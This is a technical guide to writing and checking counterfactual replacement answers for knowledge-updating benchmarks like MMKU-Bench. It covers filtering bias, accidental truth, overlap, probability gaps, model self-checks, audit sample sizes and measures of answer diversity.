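Any filter that keeps only questions the model already answers correctly favours famous subjects, because models are more likely to know facts that appear often in their training data. Saynova and colleagues relied on this when they used Wikipedia page views to estimate what a model had memorised. Stricter filters increase the bias, as does requiring two models to know the same fact. The remaining facts may be harder to update than average, because the model has seen the original answers so often. The bias also complicates MMKU-Bench's comparison between updates and unknown knowledge, because only the facts chosen for updating had to pass the filter. Builders can't remove the bias without including facts the model doesn't know, but they can report page views for the subjects and score famous and obscure ones separately.

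A filtered set is also specific to the models used to filter it. Saynova and colleagues obtained 580 facts for Llama 2 7B and 601 for Llama 2 13B with the same procedure that left 191 for GPT-2 XL. The 100% starting accuracy in MMKU-Bench likewise holds only for the two models that Fu and colleagues used. A newer model will probably miss some of those questions, and it will know many others that the filter removed because the older models got them wrong.

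Anyone testing a newer model therefore has to run the filter again. Refiltering the full pool gives the most items, but they need new answers, and the scores are no longer comparable with the old ones. Refiltering only the published items keeps the questions the same, but the set shrinks with every model that has to answer them correctly. Testers can also keep all the items and record which ones each model knew beforehand, as Rosati and colleagues did. They can then score updates and additions separately for each model, and compare models on the items that all of them knew.

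## Writing the new answer

Each question that passes the known-answer filter needs a new answer that conflicts with the original and that a tester can find in a model's reply. The short prompt that Fu and colleagues gave to GPT-4o prevents several common faults but does not prevent others that can make an item useless.

### The MMKU-Bench prompt

The prompt sets five rules and adds a list of forbidden answers. Some of the rules matter because the scoring program searches each reply for the new answer. The table pairs each requirement with an answer that breaks it. The original answer is "Canada" unless the table gives another.

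| Requirement | Answer that breaks it | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: differ from the original answer | "Canada" | A model that has learned nothing passes |
| Rule 2: not be a synonym, paraphrase or equivalent | "1,200 centimetres" for "12 metres" | The fact stays the same, so the model has nothing to update |
| Rule 3: belong to the same semantic category | "Pine forests" | An animal can live in pine forests in Canada, so the model can learn the new answer and keep the old one |
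| Rule 4: have one to five words | "The lowlands of northern and eastern Germany" | The correct reply "Germany" doesn't contain the whole phrase and scores zero |
| Rule 5: consist of the answer text only | "Germany (a counterfactual answer)" | No normal reply contains the comment, and in training text the comment would label the new fact as false |
| Avoid the forbidden answers | "France", when France is on the list | The set gains an answer that the builder had ruled out |

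Rule 3 leaves "semantic category" undefined. Canada is both a country and a place, so replacing it with "Ontario" passes on a loose reading but fails on a strict one. The vagueness is useful because the rule also works for answers that fit no standard type, such as the style of a church or the plant that a caterpillar eats.

Rule 4 is too loose for short answers. "The Federal Republic of Germany" has five words and breaks no rule, but a tester who searches for that phrase will mark "Germany" as wrong. The prompt in *CiPO* limits the new answer to the length of the original, which would exclude the long form. It would also exclude "New Zealand" as a replacement for "Canada", so a better instruction is to use the shortest common name. The builder can also store several accepted names for each answer.

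A more basic flaw is that the prompt's rules refer to the original answer, but its input has fields only for the question and the forbidden answers. The original answer presumably goes in the forbidden list, and if the list has other entries, GPT-4o has to work out which one is the original. Giving the original answer its own line would fix this. The forbidden list would still be useful for other names of the original answer and other answers the builder knows to be true. The list can also help spread the new answers over the whole set, which a later section covers.

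### Other sources of new answers

Other builders have taken new answers from databases, existing question sets and different prompts. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact from ParaRel, a collection of facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object. They drew each false object from a weighted sample of all the ParaRel facts with the same relation. For example, one record places Liberty Island in Scotland.

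This procedure keeps the candidates in a narrower category than Rule 3 does, because each one already answers a question of the same kind. But the builder needs a relation label for every question and has a limited choice of answers. CounterFact has 749 different objects for its 21,919 records, or about 60 per relation. Meng and colleagues also don't describe checking that the sampled object is false for the subject, which could matter when a relation has several true objects.

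Longpre and colleagues used broader labels, sorting answers into people, dates, numbers, organisations and locations. They then replaced the answers in four ways. Their example is the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", whose original answer is "Saint Peter".

- **Corpus substitution** takes another answer of the same type from the dataset, such as the fashion designer Mary Quant.
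- **Popularity substitution** takes any Wikidata entry of the same type whose monthly Wikipedia page views fall in a chosen range, such as John Wayne.
- **Alias substitution** takes another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter".
- **Type-swap substitution** takes an answer of a different type, such as the United Nations.

Corpus and popularity substitution can both supply new answers for an updating test. Alias substitution breaks Rule 2, and type-swap substitution breaks Rule 3. Longpre and colleagues included these last two to see how models react to harmless rewording and to nonsense.

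The researchers judged 98% of passages made by popularity substitution fluent, the same as for the originals, compared with 84% for corpus substitution. The comparison may favor popularity substitution because they tested it only with people, who are easy to interchange. They also found that a model adopted popular substitutes more often than obscure ones on questions close to its training data. A builder should therefore record how well known each new answer is, since a famous replacement may make an item easier.

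Broad types allow some odd answers. In one altered passage, the number of farmers in the United States changed from "3.2 million" to "1000 sq metres", which is also a number but measures area.

A language model can avoid that mistake if its instructions suit the kind of answer. In *Propagation and Pitfalls*, Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024) built ReCoE, a test set of 5,037 questions that require reasoning such as comparing, sorting or counting. They had Claude, a language model from Anthropic, write the false answers. It replaced a named entity with a similar one and a number with a close but different one, and in an ordered list, it swapped two items. If the question offered two options, the new answer had to be the other option. For yes/no questions, which they treated separately, the only possible new answer was the opposite one.

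Some of these forms don't suit a test like MMKU-Bench. If a question has only two possible answers, a model that stops giving the old one gets the new one right by default. Reordered lists are hard to score because the F1 score, one of the measures Fu and colleagues use, compares the words in the reply with those in the expected answer and ignores their order. "Victoria, Nanaimo, Seattle" and "Nanaimo, Victoria, Seattle" would therefore score the same. A builder who uses these measures should leave out both kinds of question.

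Kehelella and Dutta (2026) describe a more recent procedure in *COFFEQA*. They wanted training examples for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, but a test builder could also use their first two steps. First, GPT-4o-mini assigns the answer to one of the five types that Longpre and colleagues used, and the researchers drop any answer that doesn't fit. The model then proposes one alternative of the same type that is "CLOSE" to the original in scale, category or context but "clearly DIFFERENT" from it. The prompt lists the alternatives already tried for that item so that the model doesn't repeat them.

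The prompt for the alternative shows GPT-4o-mini the original answer and its type but not the question, so the model can't check whether its proposal is true or fits the question's wording. This matters less in Kehelella and Dutta's setting, because a third step rewrites an accompanying passage to support the new answer, and the student model is supposed to rely on that passage. An updating test usually has no such passage, so the MMKU-Bench prompt suits it better. That prompt also doesn't require dropping answers outside the five types, which would exclude many facts about plants and buildings.

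### New answers that are accidentally true

No rule in the MMKU-Bench prompt requires the new answer to be false. Suppose a bird breeds in both Canada and the United States, and the original answer names only Canada. "United States" is a different country, isn't a synonym and has two words, so it satisfies every rule. But a model can learn this answer without unlearning anything, and may already have learned it.

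Fu and colleagues included the missing rule in another prompt, which asks GPT-4o to write wrong options for their multiple-choice questions. It requires every option to be "incorrect for the given question". The same requirement belongs in the rewriting prompt. Three human reviewers checked the edited answers, but a reviewer would have to know a bird's full range to notice this fault.

Even when a prompt asks for a false answer, the new answer may not contradict the original. The prompt in *CiPO* asks for an incorrect answer that changes all the facts in the original. One of the paper's questions asks for an award that a fictional author, Kalkidan Abera, has received. The original answer is the International Health Literature Award and the new one is the African Union Prize for Literature. An author can win both, so both answers can be true. The problem comes from the question, which allows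 several correct answers because it asks for "an award".

To test for accidental truth, the builder needs evidence about the subject. Hua and colleagues automated this check for ReCoE:

1. Claude writes relevant facts about the original answer and the new one.
2. A program searches for related Wikipedia pages and picks out the five most relevant paragraphs for each fact.
3. Claude compares each fact with those paragraphs and corrects it if they disagree.
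4. Claude decides whether the corrected facts support the original answer and rule out the new one. The researchers discard the item if either condition fails.

The last step also removes questions whose original answer has gone out of date. The procedure can still leave errors in the details. In Hua and colleagues' example, the corrected text dates two of the Chicago Blackhawks' Stanley Cup wins to 1933 and 1937 instead of 1934 and 1938. The wrong dates don't affect the item, because the question depends only on the number of wins.

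A builder who has a Wikipedia article about each subject can use a shorter version of the test. The builder gives a language model the article, the question and the new answer, and uses it to classify whether the article confirms the answer, rules it out or leaves it open. The builder keeps only the answers that the article rules out. If the new answer is that a bird breeds in the United States, an article that mentions only breeding sites in Canada leaves it open, but a complete breeding range would confirm it or rule it out. The test is easier for facts that normally have a single value, such as the year a bridge opened, because the original answer rules out any other.

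### New answers that overlap with the original

A new answer can also overlap with the original. If "Ontario" replaces "Canada" as the place where the animal lives, the model can learn the new answer without replacing the original, because Ontario is in Canada. A reply of "Ontario, Canada" would then count as both correct and outdated. If "Canada" replaces "Ontario", the new answer is already true. Dates, materials and biological groups can overlap in the same way, as with "1889" and "July 1889" or "stone" and "limestone".

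Rule 2 addresses this only by accident, because its example of equivalent expressions is England and the United Kingdom, and England is only a part of the United Kingdom. The example may discourage GPT-4o from choosing a new answer that contains the old one or is part of it, but the rule itself mentions only synonyms, paraphrases and equivalents. The builder can test for the problem directly by asking a language model whether both answers could be correct at once, and reject the new one if they could. For places, the builder can check a geographical database to see whether one lies inside the other.

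Two answers can also overlap as text even when they name different things. If "Virginia" replaces "West Virginia", a model that still gives the old answer passes because its reply contains "Virginia". If the replacement goes the other way, every correct reply also counts as outdated because it contains the old answer. Numbers have the same problem if the program compares characters, since "15 metres" contains "5 metres". The builder can catch these cases by using the scoring program to search each answer for the other and rejecting the pair if either search finds a match.

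### New answers that contradict the question

Some questions contain details that limit which answers are possible. If a question asks in which year a church was rebuilt after the earthquake of 1755, the new answer can't be "1690", even though that is a year, is false and doesn't overlap with the original answer. Similarly, "Canada" can't be the answer to a question that begins "Which European country".

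Hua and colleagues include a similar example in their checking prompt, where the question is who the tallest guitarist is and the answer is Marc Colombo, an American football player. If a model rejects such an answer, the tester can't tell whether the injection failed or the model learned the answer but rejected it because of the conflict.

The builder can test whether a new answer contradicts its question by combining the two into one statement and asking a language model whether any parts of it conflict, regardless of whether it is true. "Workers rebuilt this church in 1690 after the earthquake of 1755" fails, while "This animal lives in Germany" passes because it is consistent, even though it is false.

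In MMKU-Bench, the new answer must also be checked against a text-only version of each question. Fu and colleagues write this version by replacing phrases such as "this animal" with the subject's name, which can give away the original answer. The new answer "Germany" doesn't conflict with "this animal", but it looks strange in a question about the Vancouver Island marmot.

The picture can also conflict with the new answer. The rewriting prompt contains only text, so GPT-4o could give "blue" as a flower's new color when the photograph shows yellow petals. A model that still answered "yellow" would be describing the picture correctly. It is safest to leave out questions whose answers are visible in the picture.

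### How far the new answer should be from the old one

Even among answers that pass all these tests, some are much more likely than others in the eyes of the model. The builder can measure this by comparing the probabilities that the unmodified model gives to the two answers:

gap = log *P*(original answer | question) − log *P*(new answer | question)

The new answer is near if the gap is small and far if it is large. The figures below are invented to show the scale.

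| Answer | Probability before injection | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (original) | 60% | 0 |
| United States | 15% | 1.4 |
| Germany | 1% | 4.1 |
| Vanuatu | 0.001% | 11.0 |

Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because the model has to produce more words, so the comparison works best between answers of similar length.

Near answers are plausible, but they can make updating look easier than it is. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, pointed out that earlier tests had taken their new answers from the model's own list of likely outputs. They measured the effect on zsRE with BART-base, a small language model, and an editing method they had trained themselves. The edits succeeded 97.4% of the time when the new answer came from the model's list, and 94.5% when it was the true answer to a question the model had got wrong, so the failure rate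 roughly doubled. Hase and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated how well editing methods can correct a model.

They compared likely answers with true corrections, so their result doesn't show how much harder an unlikely false answer would be. Meng and colleagues cited the result to explain why CounterFact needed harder targets, but they only partly succeeded in providing them. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22% of CounterFact cases, and GPT-J did so in 16%. One likely reason is that the models often hadn't learned the true answer. Drawing a random answer from the same relation therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be much less likely than the true one, so the builder has to compare the two probabilities for each item.

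Near answers cause another problem in an updating test. Suppose an injection weakens the model's association with "Canada" but teaches it nothing about Germany or any other country. The model then gives its second most likely answer. If that answer is "United States" and the builder chose "United States" as the new answer, the failed injection would count as a success.

Language models often share the same wrong answers, so the first replacement GPT-4o generates may well be the second choice of the model under test. A prompt that asks for a close alternative, as Kehelella and Dutta's does, increases this risk. The MMKU-Bench prompt doesn't specify how close the new answer should be to the original, but GPT-4o may still tend to produce close ones.

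Very distant answers have the opposite problem, because a model may treat them as absurd. In the type-swap experiment by Longpre and colleagues, a name sometimes replaced a date or a number in the passage. On questions whose answers the model had seen in training, it chose the original over the substitute at least 83% of the time. The model may have been right to reject a doubtful source, and the result is weak evidence about whether it can learn a reasonable update. Vanuatu is at least a country, but a model that has learned that the animal needs a cold climate could still reject it. A later section covers how plausibility affects what a model learns to treat as true.

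Choosing a new answer close to the original doesn't guarantee that a model will give it, either. Kehelella and Dutta fine-tuned Qwen2.5 to answer questions from a passage, and it gave the expected answer to 73% of the original TriviaQA items but only 31% of those with a close substitute. On SQuAD, another question set, the rate fell only from 84% to 79%. The drop may have been larger on TriviaQA because its facts are better known and so harder to override, or because its rewritten passages were worse.

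For most updating tests, the best new answer lies between these extremes. It should be possible for that kind of subject and reasonably well known, but not one of the model's most likely answers. The builder can check this by asking the unmodified model for its five most likely answers and rejecting any new answer that appears among them. The builder has to repeat this check for every model under test, because their likely answers may differ. Recording the gap for each item also lets the tester see later whether a method succeeds only on near answers.

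### One question worked through

Suppose the question is "In which country does this fish live in the wild?" and the picture shows a copper redhorse, a freshwater fish that lives only in Quebec. The original answer is "Canada", and the models being tested give that answer.

GPT-4o first generates "Quebec". It is a single word and names a place, so it could pass a loose reading of the five rules. The text search finds no overlap because neither name contains the other. But a fish that lives in Quebec also lives in Canada, so both answers are correct. The builder rejects "Quebec", adds it to the forbidden list and prompts the model again.

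The second proposal is "United States". It passes all five rules. It is false, because the fish lives only in Quebec, and it doesn't overlap with "Canada" or conflict with the question. The builder then checks the unmodified models' most likely answers, and "United States" ranks second for one of them. An injection that only weakened "Canada" could therefore produce "United States", so the builder rejects it too.

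The third proposal is "Germany". It is a one-word country name, and the fish's known range doesn't include Germany. "This fish lives in the wild in Germany" doesn't contradict itself, and neither does the text-only version, since the name "copper redhorse" doesn't refer to a place. Germany isn't among either model's five most likely answers, but it has rivers where a freshwater fish could live. The builder accepts "Germany" and stores it in that short form, with "Deutschland" and "Federal Republic of Germany" as alternative names.

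## Checking each new answer

A language model that writes thousands of new answers will sometimes fail to follow its instructions, so a builder needs a way to find the bad answers. For MMKU-Bench, Fu and colleagues used a second language-model call, the self-check, which looks for only one kind of fault, and then human review.

### The MMKU-Bench self-check

The model receives the question, the original answer and the edited answer, which is the new answer from the rewriting step. It has three rules to follow:

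1. If the edited answer means the same as the original or paraphrases it, write a completely new, counterfactual answer that doesn't overlap in meaning with the original.
2. Otherwise, return the edited answer unchanged.
3. Output only the final answer, with no explanation.

Rule 2 is what limits the check. The table shows what the rules require for several faulty replacements for "Canada".

| Edited answer | Fault | Required action |
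|---|---|---|
| "The Canadian provinces" | Equivalent to the original | Replace |
| "Quebec" | Lies inside the original | Return unchanged |
| "Pine forests" | Wrong category | Return unchanged |
| "United States", for a bird that breeds in both countries | True | Return unchanged |
| "The lowlands of northern and eastern Germany" | Too long | Return unchanged |

The ban on overlapping meanings applies only to replacements, so "Quebec" passes as a first answer even though it would break the rules as a replacement. Replacements don't have to meet the first answer's limits on length and category, and Fu and colleagues describe no second check of them. The self-check prompt tests only one of the constraints, and it can't ensure diverse answers because the model is given one item at a time. Fu and colleagues nevertheless write that the self-check ensures both diversity and strict adherence to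 their constraints.

The prompt also combines judging with rewriting. It returns only an answer, so the builder has to compare that with the edited answer to see whether the model changed anything. A better prompt would have the model reply "same" or "different", and the builder would send the failures back to the rewriting prompt, which contains the other rules. The builder could then also count the failures, a figure that Fu and colleagues don't report.

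### Can a model check its own answers?

Language models are good at judging whether two short answers mean the same thing. Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, collected about 37,000 answers to questions about pictures that automatic scoring had marked wrong. For example, one model had answered "Air France" where the expected answer was "Airfrance". DeepSeek-Chat then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people reviewed 570 of its decisions. The reviewers agreed with 97.6% of its acceptances, and it accepted 95.5% of the answers they considered acceptable. Most rewrites should be easier to judge than these, because the new answer is plainly different from the old one, as "Germany" is from "Canada".

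The hard cases are those where the checker fails to recognize that two names refer to the same thing. If GPT-4o misses that hawthorn and whitethorn are the same shrub, it may replace "hawthorn" with "whitethorn" as the plant a caterpillar eats, then approve the new answer when checking it. A related model may make the same mistake, because related models tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes this as a problem for using one model to judge another.

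Models can also overlook errors that they have the knowledge to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models missed, on average, 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that adding the word "Wait" reduced this figure by 89.3%, which suggests that the models had the ability but weren't using it. If the check runs in a new session, the MMKU-Bench prompt probably avoids most of this problem, because the model receives the edited answer as input and treats it like anyone else's answer.

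A new session can't give a model knowledge it lacks, but a different model might have that knowledge. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Pairing one review by the model that wrote the material, in a new session, with one by a different model caught 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model caught 42.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than from the difference between models. A cheap outside model did no better than the original one.

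A model that checks its own answers can also raise too many false alarms. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had a Gemini model solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems. When the same model reviewed its solutions, it rejected 85% of the wrong ones but also 35% of the correct ones. A reviewer from another model family rejected 56% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones. Part of the difference arose because 16% of the outside reviewer's reports were unreadable and counted as acceptances. In this experiment, most false alarms did no harm because the solver kept its answer in 15 of 18 cases. In the MMKU-Bench self-check, the checker writes the replacement itself, so every false alarm changes an answer.

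These studies used much harder tasks than comparing two short answers, so their percentages don't apply here. Their results still support using a capable model from another developer as the checker, rather than calling the model that wrote the answer again.

### When the checker knows the true answer

Some checks require a model to treat a false answer as correct for the test, and models can do this poorly. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave models a question, a reference answer and a reply, and asked whether the reply was correct according to the reference. When they replaced the reference with a plausible false one, GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of general questions fell from 96.9% to 83.9%. On science questions, where the false reference was a random answer of the same type, its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the same as random guessing.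 The models often rejected replies that matched the false reference.

More detailed instructions helped little. Larger models weren't reliably better, but GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. The choice of model therefore matters more than the wording of the prompt.

The self-check is less prone to this problem because it only compares two answers, neither of which has to be true. The risk is greater when a model checks whether a background story supports "Germany" or whether the reply "Germany" deserves a point.

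### Other checks and their reported accuracy

*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) checks new answers in a fresh GPT-4o session. GPT-4o first wrote a plausible wrong answer to each open question and then a passage of about 100 words supporting it. For true/false questions, the researchers reversed the answer. A new GPT-4o session then received the question, the passage and both answers, and was asked to pick the answer that the passage supported. Its instructions included the sentence "The correctness of the answer does not matter." The researchers kept an item only if the model picked the false answer.

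About 95.5% of the true/false items and 97.9% of the open ones passed, but these rates don't show how many of the passing items were sound. The check tests whether the passage fits the new answer, not whether the two answers differ. If the new answer were "the Canadian provinces" and the passage used that phrase, the model could pick it over "Canada" and the item would pass. The prompt also always listed the original answer as A and the false one as B, so a model that tended to choose B would pass every item. Randomizing the order would fix this. Still, producing 29,000 validated items cost only $77.83, or about a quarter of a cent each.

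Gu and colleagues checked whether each passage supported its answer by using an entailment model, a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. They reviewed 100 samples by hand and found the model accurate on 98 of them. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

A builder without passages can use an entailment model on the answers themselves, by turning each answer into a statement and testing whether each statement implies the other. If both do, the answers are equivalent. If the implication holds in only one direction, one answer contains the other, a fault that the self-check lets through. For example, "This animal lives in Quebec" implies "This animal lives in Canada", but not the reverse. The model must have learned that Quebec is in Canada to detect this, so the builder should test it on such pairs first.

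Three annotators reviewed the material for Fu and colleagues over several rounds, using an interface built for the purpose. One of their tasks was to check that the edited answers were correct. Since the edited answers are false by design, "correct" presumably means that they follow the rules. The review may have removed many faults, but the paper doesn't report an error rate, so the number remaining is unknown. It also doesn't report how often the annotators agreed or whether all three saw every item.

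### How many faults a check leaves behind

Suppose GPT-4o writes 10,000 new answers, and 4% of them mean the same as the original answer. Suppose the check catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Returned unchanged | Replaced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Different from the original | 9,408 | 192 | 9,600 |
| Total | 9,448 | 552 | 10,000 |

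The check leaves 40 equivalents in the set and replaces 192 sound answers, so more than a third of the replacements are unnecessary. The assumed rates are realistic. The judge that Ye and colleagues tested caught 95.5%, and if the reviewed sample was typical of the whole, its other results imply a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

The 552 replacements can contain faults too. If 4% of them are equivalents, they add 22 faults to the 40 already in the set. The rate is probably higher among the 360 questions that produced an equivalent the first time, because some answers have many names. If a fifth of those questions produce another equivalent, and 4% of the other 192 produce one, the replacements add about 80 faults, for a total of about 120. Checking the replacements takes only 552 more calls and would reduce the 80 faults to about 8.

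Repeating the same check on the whole set would help less, because the model would probably miss the same 40 equivalents. A checker from another model family that caught half of them would leave 20, but if its false-alarm rate were the same, it would also flag nearly 200 sound answers.

These figures cover only equivalents. Suppose another 3% of the answers, or 300, are accidentally true. The equivalence check isn't designed to catch them and replaces only about six by chance, so 294 remain. In this example, adding a check for accidental truth would improve the set far more than improving the equivalence check.

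A builder can measure the checker's catch rate and false-alarm rate by testing it on pairs of answers already known to be equivalent or different. If it catches 90 of 100 equivalent pairs, its true catch rate is probably between 82% and 95%. The share of different pairs it wrongly flags as equivalent estimates its false-alarm rate.

Overall agreement with human reviewers is less useful because it can be high even when a check catches no faults. When only 4% of answers are faulty, a check that passes everything will agree with perfect reviewers 96% of the time. That is close to the agreement reported in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), where people agreed with an automatic check of whether two questions ask the same thing on 96.9% to 98.0% of 1,072 pairs.

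### How large a human audit must be

Reviewing a random sample of the finished set shows how many faults remain. If a share *p* of the items is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in *n* items is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest fault rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 300 items this is 0.99%, so a clean audit of 300 means that the fault rate is probably below 1%.

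| Fault rate to rule out | Items needed, with no faults found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of answers to audit barely depends on the size of the set, so 300 are enough for a set of 10,000 or 100,000. At a minute per answer, the audit takes five hours, whereas reviewing all 10,000 would take about 167 hours.

A sample from a good set can still contain faults. If 40 of 10,000 answers are faulty, a sample of 300 has about a 70% chance of including at least one of them. One fault in 300 raises the upper limit on the fault rate to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. The builder should report the number of faults found along with the limit, and shouldn't keep drawing samples until one is clean.

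How much precision the builder needs depends on how close the compared methods' scores are. A fault rate of 1% can move a score by at most one percentage point, which hardly matters when two injection methods are ten points apart but could matter when they are nearly tied.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every fault in the sample. If they notice only half, finding no faults in a sample of 300 rules out fault rates above 2%, not above 1%. Reviewers who see only the question and two answers will spot "the Canadian provinces" but will miss most new answers that happen to be true, so they also need an article about the subject.

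Two people who review the same sample separately can estimate how many faults they both missed. Suppose one finds eight faults, the other finds six, and four faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the faults that the first one found, so those six are probably about half of all the faults, for a total of about 12. Together they found ten, so about two remain. This assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated. If both overlook the same difficult faults, the true number is higher.

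### From cheap checks to costly ones

Each check should run before the more expensive ones, so that the later checks have fewer answers to examine.

1. A program rejects answers that are too long, contain comments or share text with the original. It also looks for refusals, since a model may decline to write something badly wrong. The researchers behind *AKEW* checked their generated paragraphs partly for this reason, giving "United Kingdom is located in Asia" as a fact that ChatGPT might refuse to describe.
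2. An entailment model or a language model from another developer decides whether the two answers are equivalent or overlap. A language model can also check the category and look for conflicts with the question. The prompts are short, so this costs little.
3. A language model compares each remaining answer with an article about the subject to see whether the answer is accidentally true. This costs more because someone has to find the articles and the model has to read them.
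4. Every rejected answer goes on that question's forbidden list, and the rewriting model tries again. The replacement starts from the first check. After three failures, the builder drops the question, which a large pool can easily spare.
5. People decide the cases where two automatic checks disagree.
6. People audit a random sample of about 300 items from the finished set, plus a separate sample of replacements if there are many. If they find a recurring fault, the builder corrects the check that should have caught it, runs that check on the whole set again and draws a new sample.

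## Keeping the new answers diverse across the set

If too many questions share the same new answer, a model can score points by guessing it, even when that answer passes every check. So the builder also has to compare the new answers with one another.

### What MMKU-Bench does about diversity

"Answer diversity" can mean that each new answer differs from the original, or that the new answers differ from one another across the set. Fu and colleagues write that their self-check ensures answer diversity, but it checks one item at a time, so it can test only for the first kind. If GPT-4o had moved every Canadian animal in the set to Germany, all of those answers would have passed.

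The list of forbidden answers in the rewriting prompt could prevent this. If a program added "Germany" to the list after a certain number of uses, GPT-4o would have to choose another country. But the paper doesn't specify what the list contains, and it may contain only the original answer. The paper links to a GitHub repository for the code and data, where the script that fills the list would show what goes into it. Counting how often each answer appears in the released data would be more useful, because even a well-kept list doesn't guarantee diverse answers.

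The paper also cites its 156 subject types and a word cloud in which "park", "museum" and "church" are prominent as evidence of diversity, but these describe the subjects of the questions, not the answers. A set could cover every type and still have new answers that place half of its subjects in Germany.

### How repetition raises a score

Suppose a set has 1,000 questions that ask for a country. The new answer is Germany for 200 of them, three other countries have 100 each, and 50 more countries have 10 each. A model that has learned no individual fact can still score in two ways:

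- If it always answers "Germany", it scores 20%.
- If it picks answers at random, as often as each one occurs in the set, it scores 7.5%.

If the 1,000 answers were spread evenly over the same 54 countries, both methods would score about 1.9%. When the spread is uneven, a model's score depends partly on how the tester generates replies. If the tester always takes the most likely reply, a model that has learned only how common each answer is will give the most common one every time. If the tester adds some randomness, the model's score moves towards the lower figure.

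Three measures describe the spread. Let *pᵢ* be the share of questions whose new answer is *i*.

- **Top-answer share** is the largest *pᵢ*, which is the score for always giving the most common answer.
- **Collision probability** is the sum of all the *pᵢ*², which is the score for guessing in proportion to the pattern. In the example it is 0.2² + 3 × 0.1² + 50 × 0.01² = 0.075.
- **Effective number of answers** is 1 divided by the collision probability. It is the number of equally common answers that would be as easy to guess, which here is about 13.

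| Spread of 1,000 new answers | Top-answer share | Collision probability | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 500, and 50 countries with 10 each | 50% | 25.5% | 4 |
| Germany 200, three countries with 100 each, and 50 with 10 each | 20% | 7.5% | 13 |
| Four countries with 100 each, and 50 with 12 each | 10% | 4.7% | 21 |
| Even spread over 54 countries | 1.9% | 1.9% | 54 |

The number of different answers is a poor measure of diversity, since it is 51 in the worst case and 54 in the other three. Entropy, another common measure, gives more weight to rare answers, so the effective number for the main example would be about 28 instead of 13. The collision probability is better for this purpose because it is the score of a guessing strategy.

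In small groups, the simple formula makes repetition look worse than it is. Ten questions with ten different answers have a collision probability of 10%, although no answer occurs twice. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, use a version that avoids this by comparing only pairs of different items. If answer *i* occurs *cᵢ* times among *N* items, the collision probability is

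Σ *cᵢ*(*cᵢ* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)).

This gives 0 for the ten questions and 7.4% for the main example.

### Which questions to count together

The builder should calculate these measures separately for each type of question. Suppose the 1,000 country questions belong to a set of 10,000, and the other 9,000 questions all have different answers. Over the whole set, Germany's share is 2% and the effective number of answers is about 1,190. But the wording of a question shows whether it asks for a country, so a model can still answer up to 20% of the country questions correctly by guessing.

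Checking finer groups can reveal that a model could score higher by guessing. If 500 of the country questions are about animals and 500 about churches, and all 200 uses of Germany fall among the animals, a model that always answers "Germany" for an animal scores 40% on that half. If one of the countries with 100 uses occurs only among the churches, the model can score 20% there by always giving that country, for 30% overall.

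The most important grouping in an updating test is by original answer, because the known-answer filter ensures that the model knows it. Suppose GPT-4o always replaces Canada with Germany, Germany with Brazil, Brazil with Japan, and so on through all 54 countries. If the original answers are evenly spread, the new ones are too, and all three measures look ideal. Yet a model that learned these 54 substitutions could give the right new answer for every animal, including those that weren't in its training data. The builder should therefore calculate the top-answer share among the new answers for each original answer, for example across all the questions whose original answer is Canada.

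Numbers need a different check because they may follow a rule without repeating. If GPT-4o tends to add ten years to a date, 1889 becomes 1899 and 1921 becomes 1931. The new dates are different, but a model can learn the shift. Counting how often each difference between the new and original numbers occurs would reveal the pattern.

Different names for the same answer should count as one. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had this problem with character names because their counting program treated "Kaelen Voss" and "Kaelen Thorne" as unrelated. Similarly, "Germany" and "Federal Republic of Germany" would count as two answers unless the builder first converts both to a standard form.

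### How much language models repeat themselves

Repetition on this scale is a realistic worry. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave each of four models five versions of a request to write a story, 1,000 times per version. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, and the name "Elias" in 26.5%.

The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and they differed little in this respect. Splitting the rewriting between models from two companies may therefore reduce repetition less than a builder hopes.

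A builder also can't predict a model's favourite answers from how common they are elsewhere. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of recent novels. Hamilton and Mimno also searched the public training data of the Allen Institute's model and found that only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in the later stages of training contained any of the 11 words. The only dependable way to find a model's favourite answers is to have it write some and count them.

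A larger instruction-following model may repeat itself more than a smaller one. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and were asked to write stories, which were compared on features such as setting and the main character's name. The stories became more varied with model size among base models, but less varied among instruction-following models. Asking for several different stories in one request increased the variety from instruction-following models, but not to the level of the base models.

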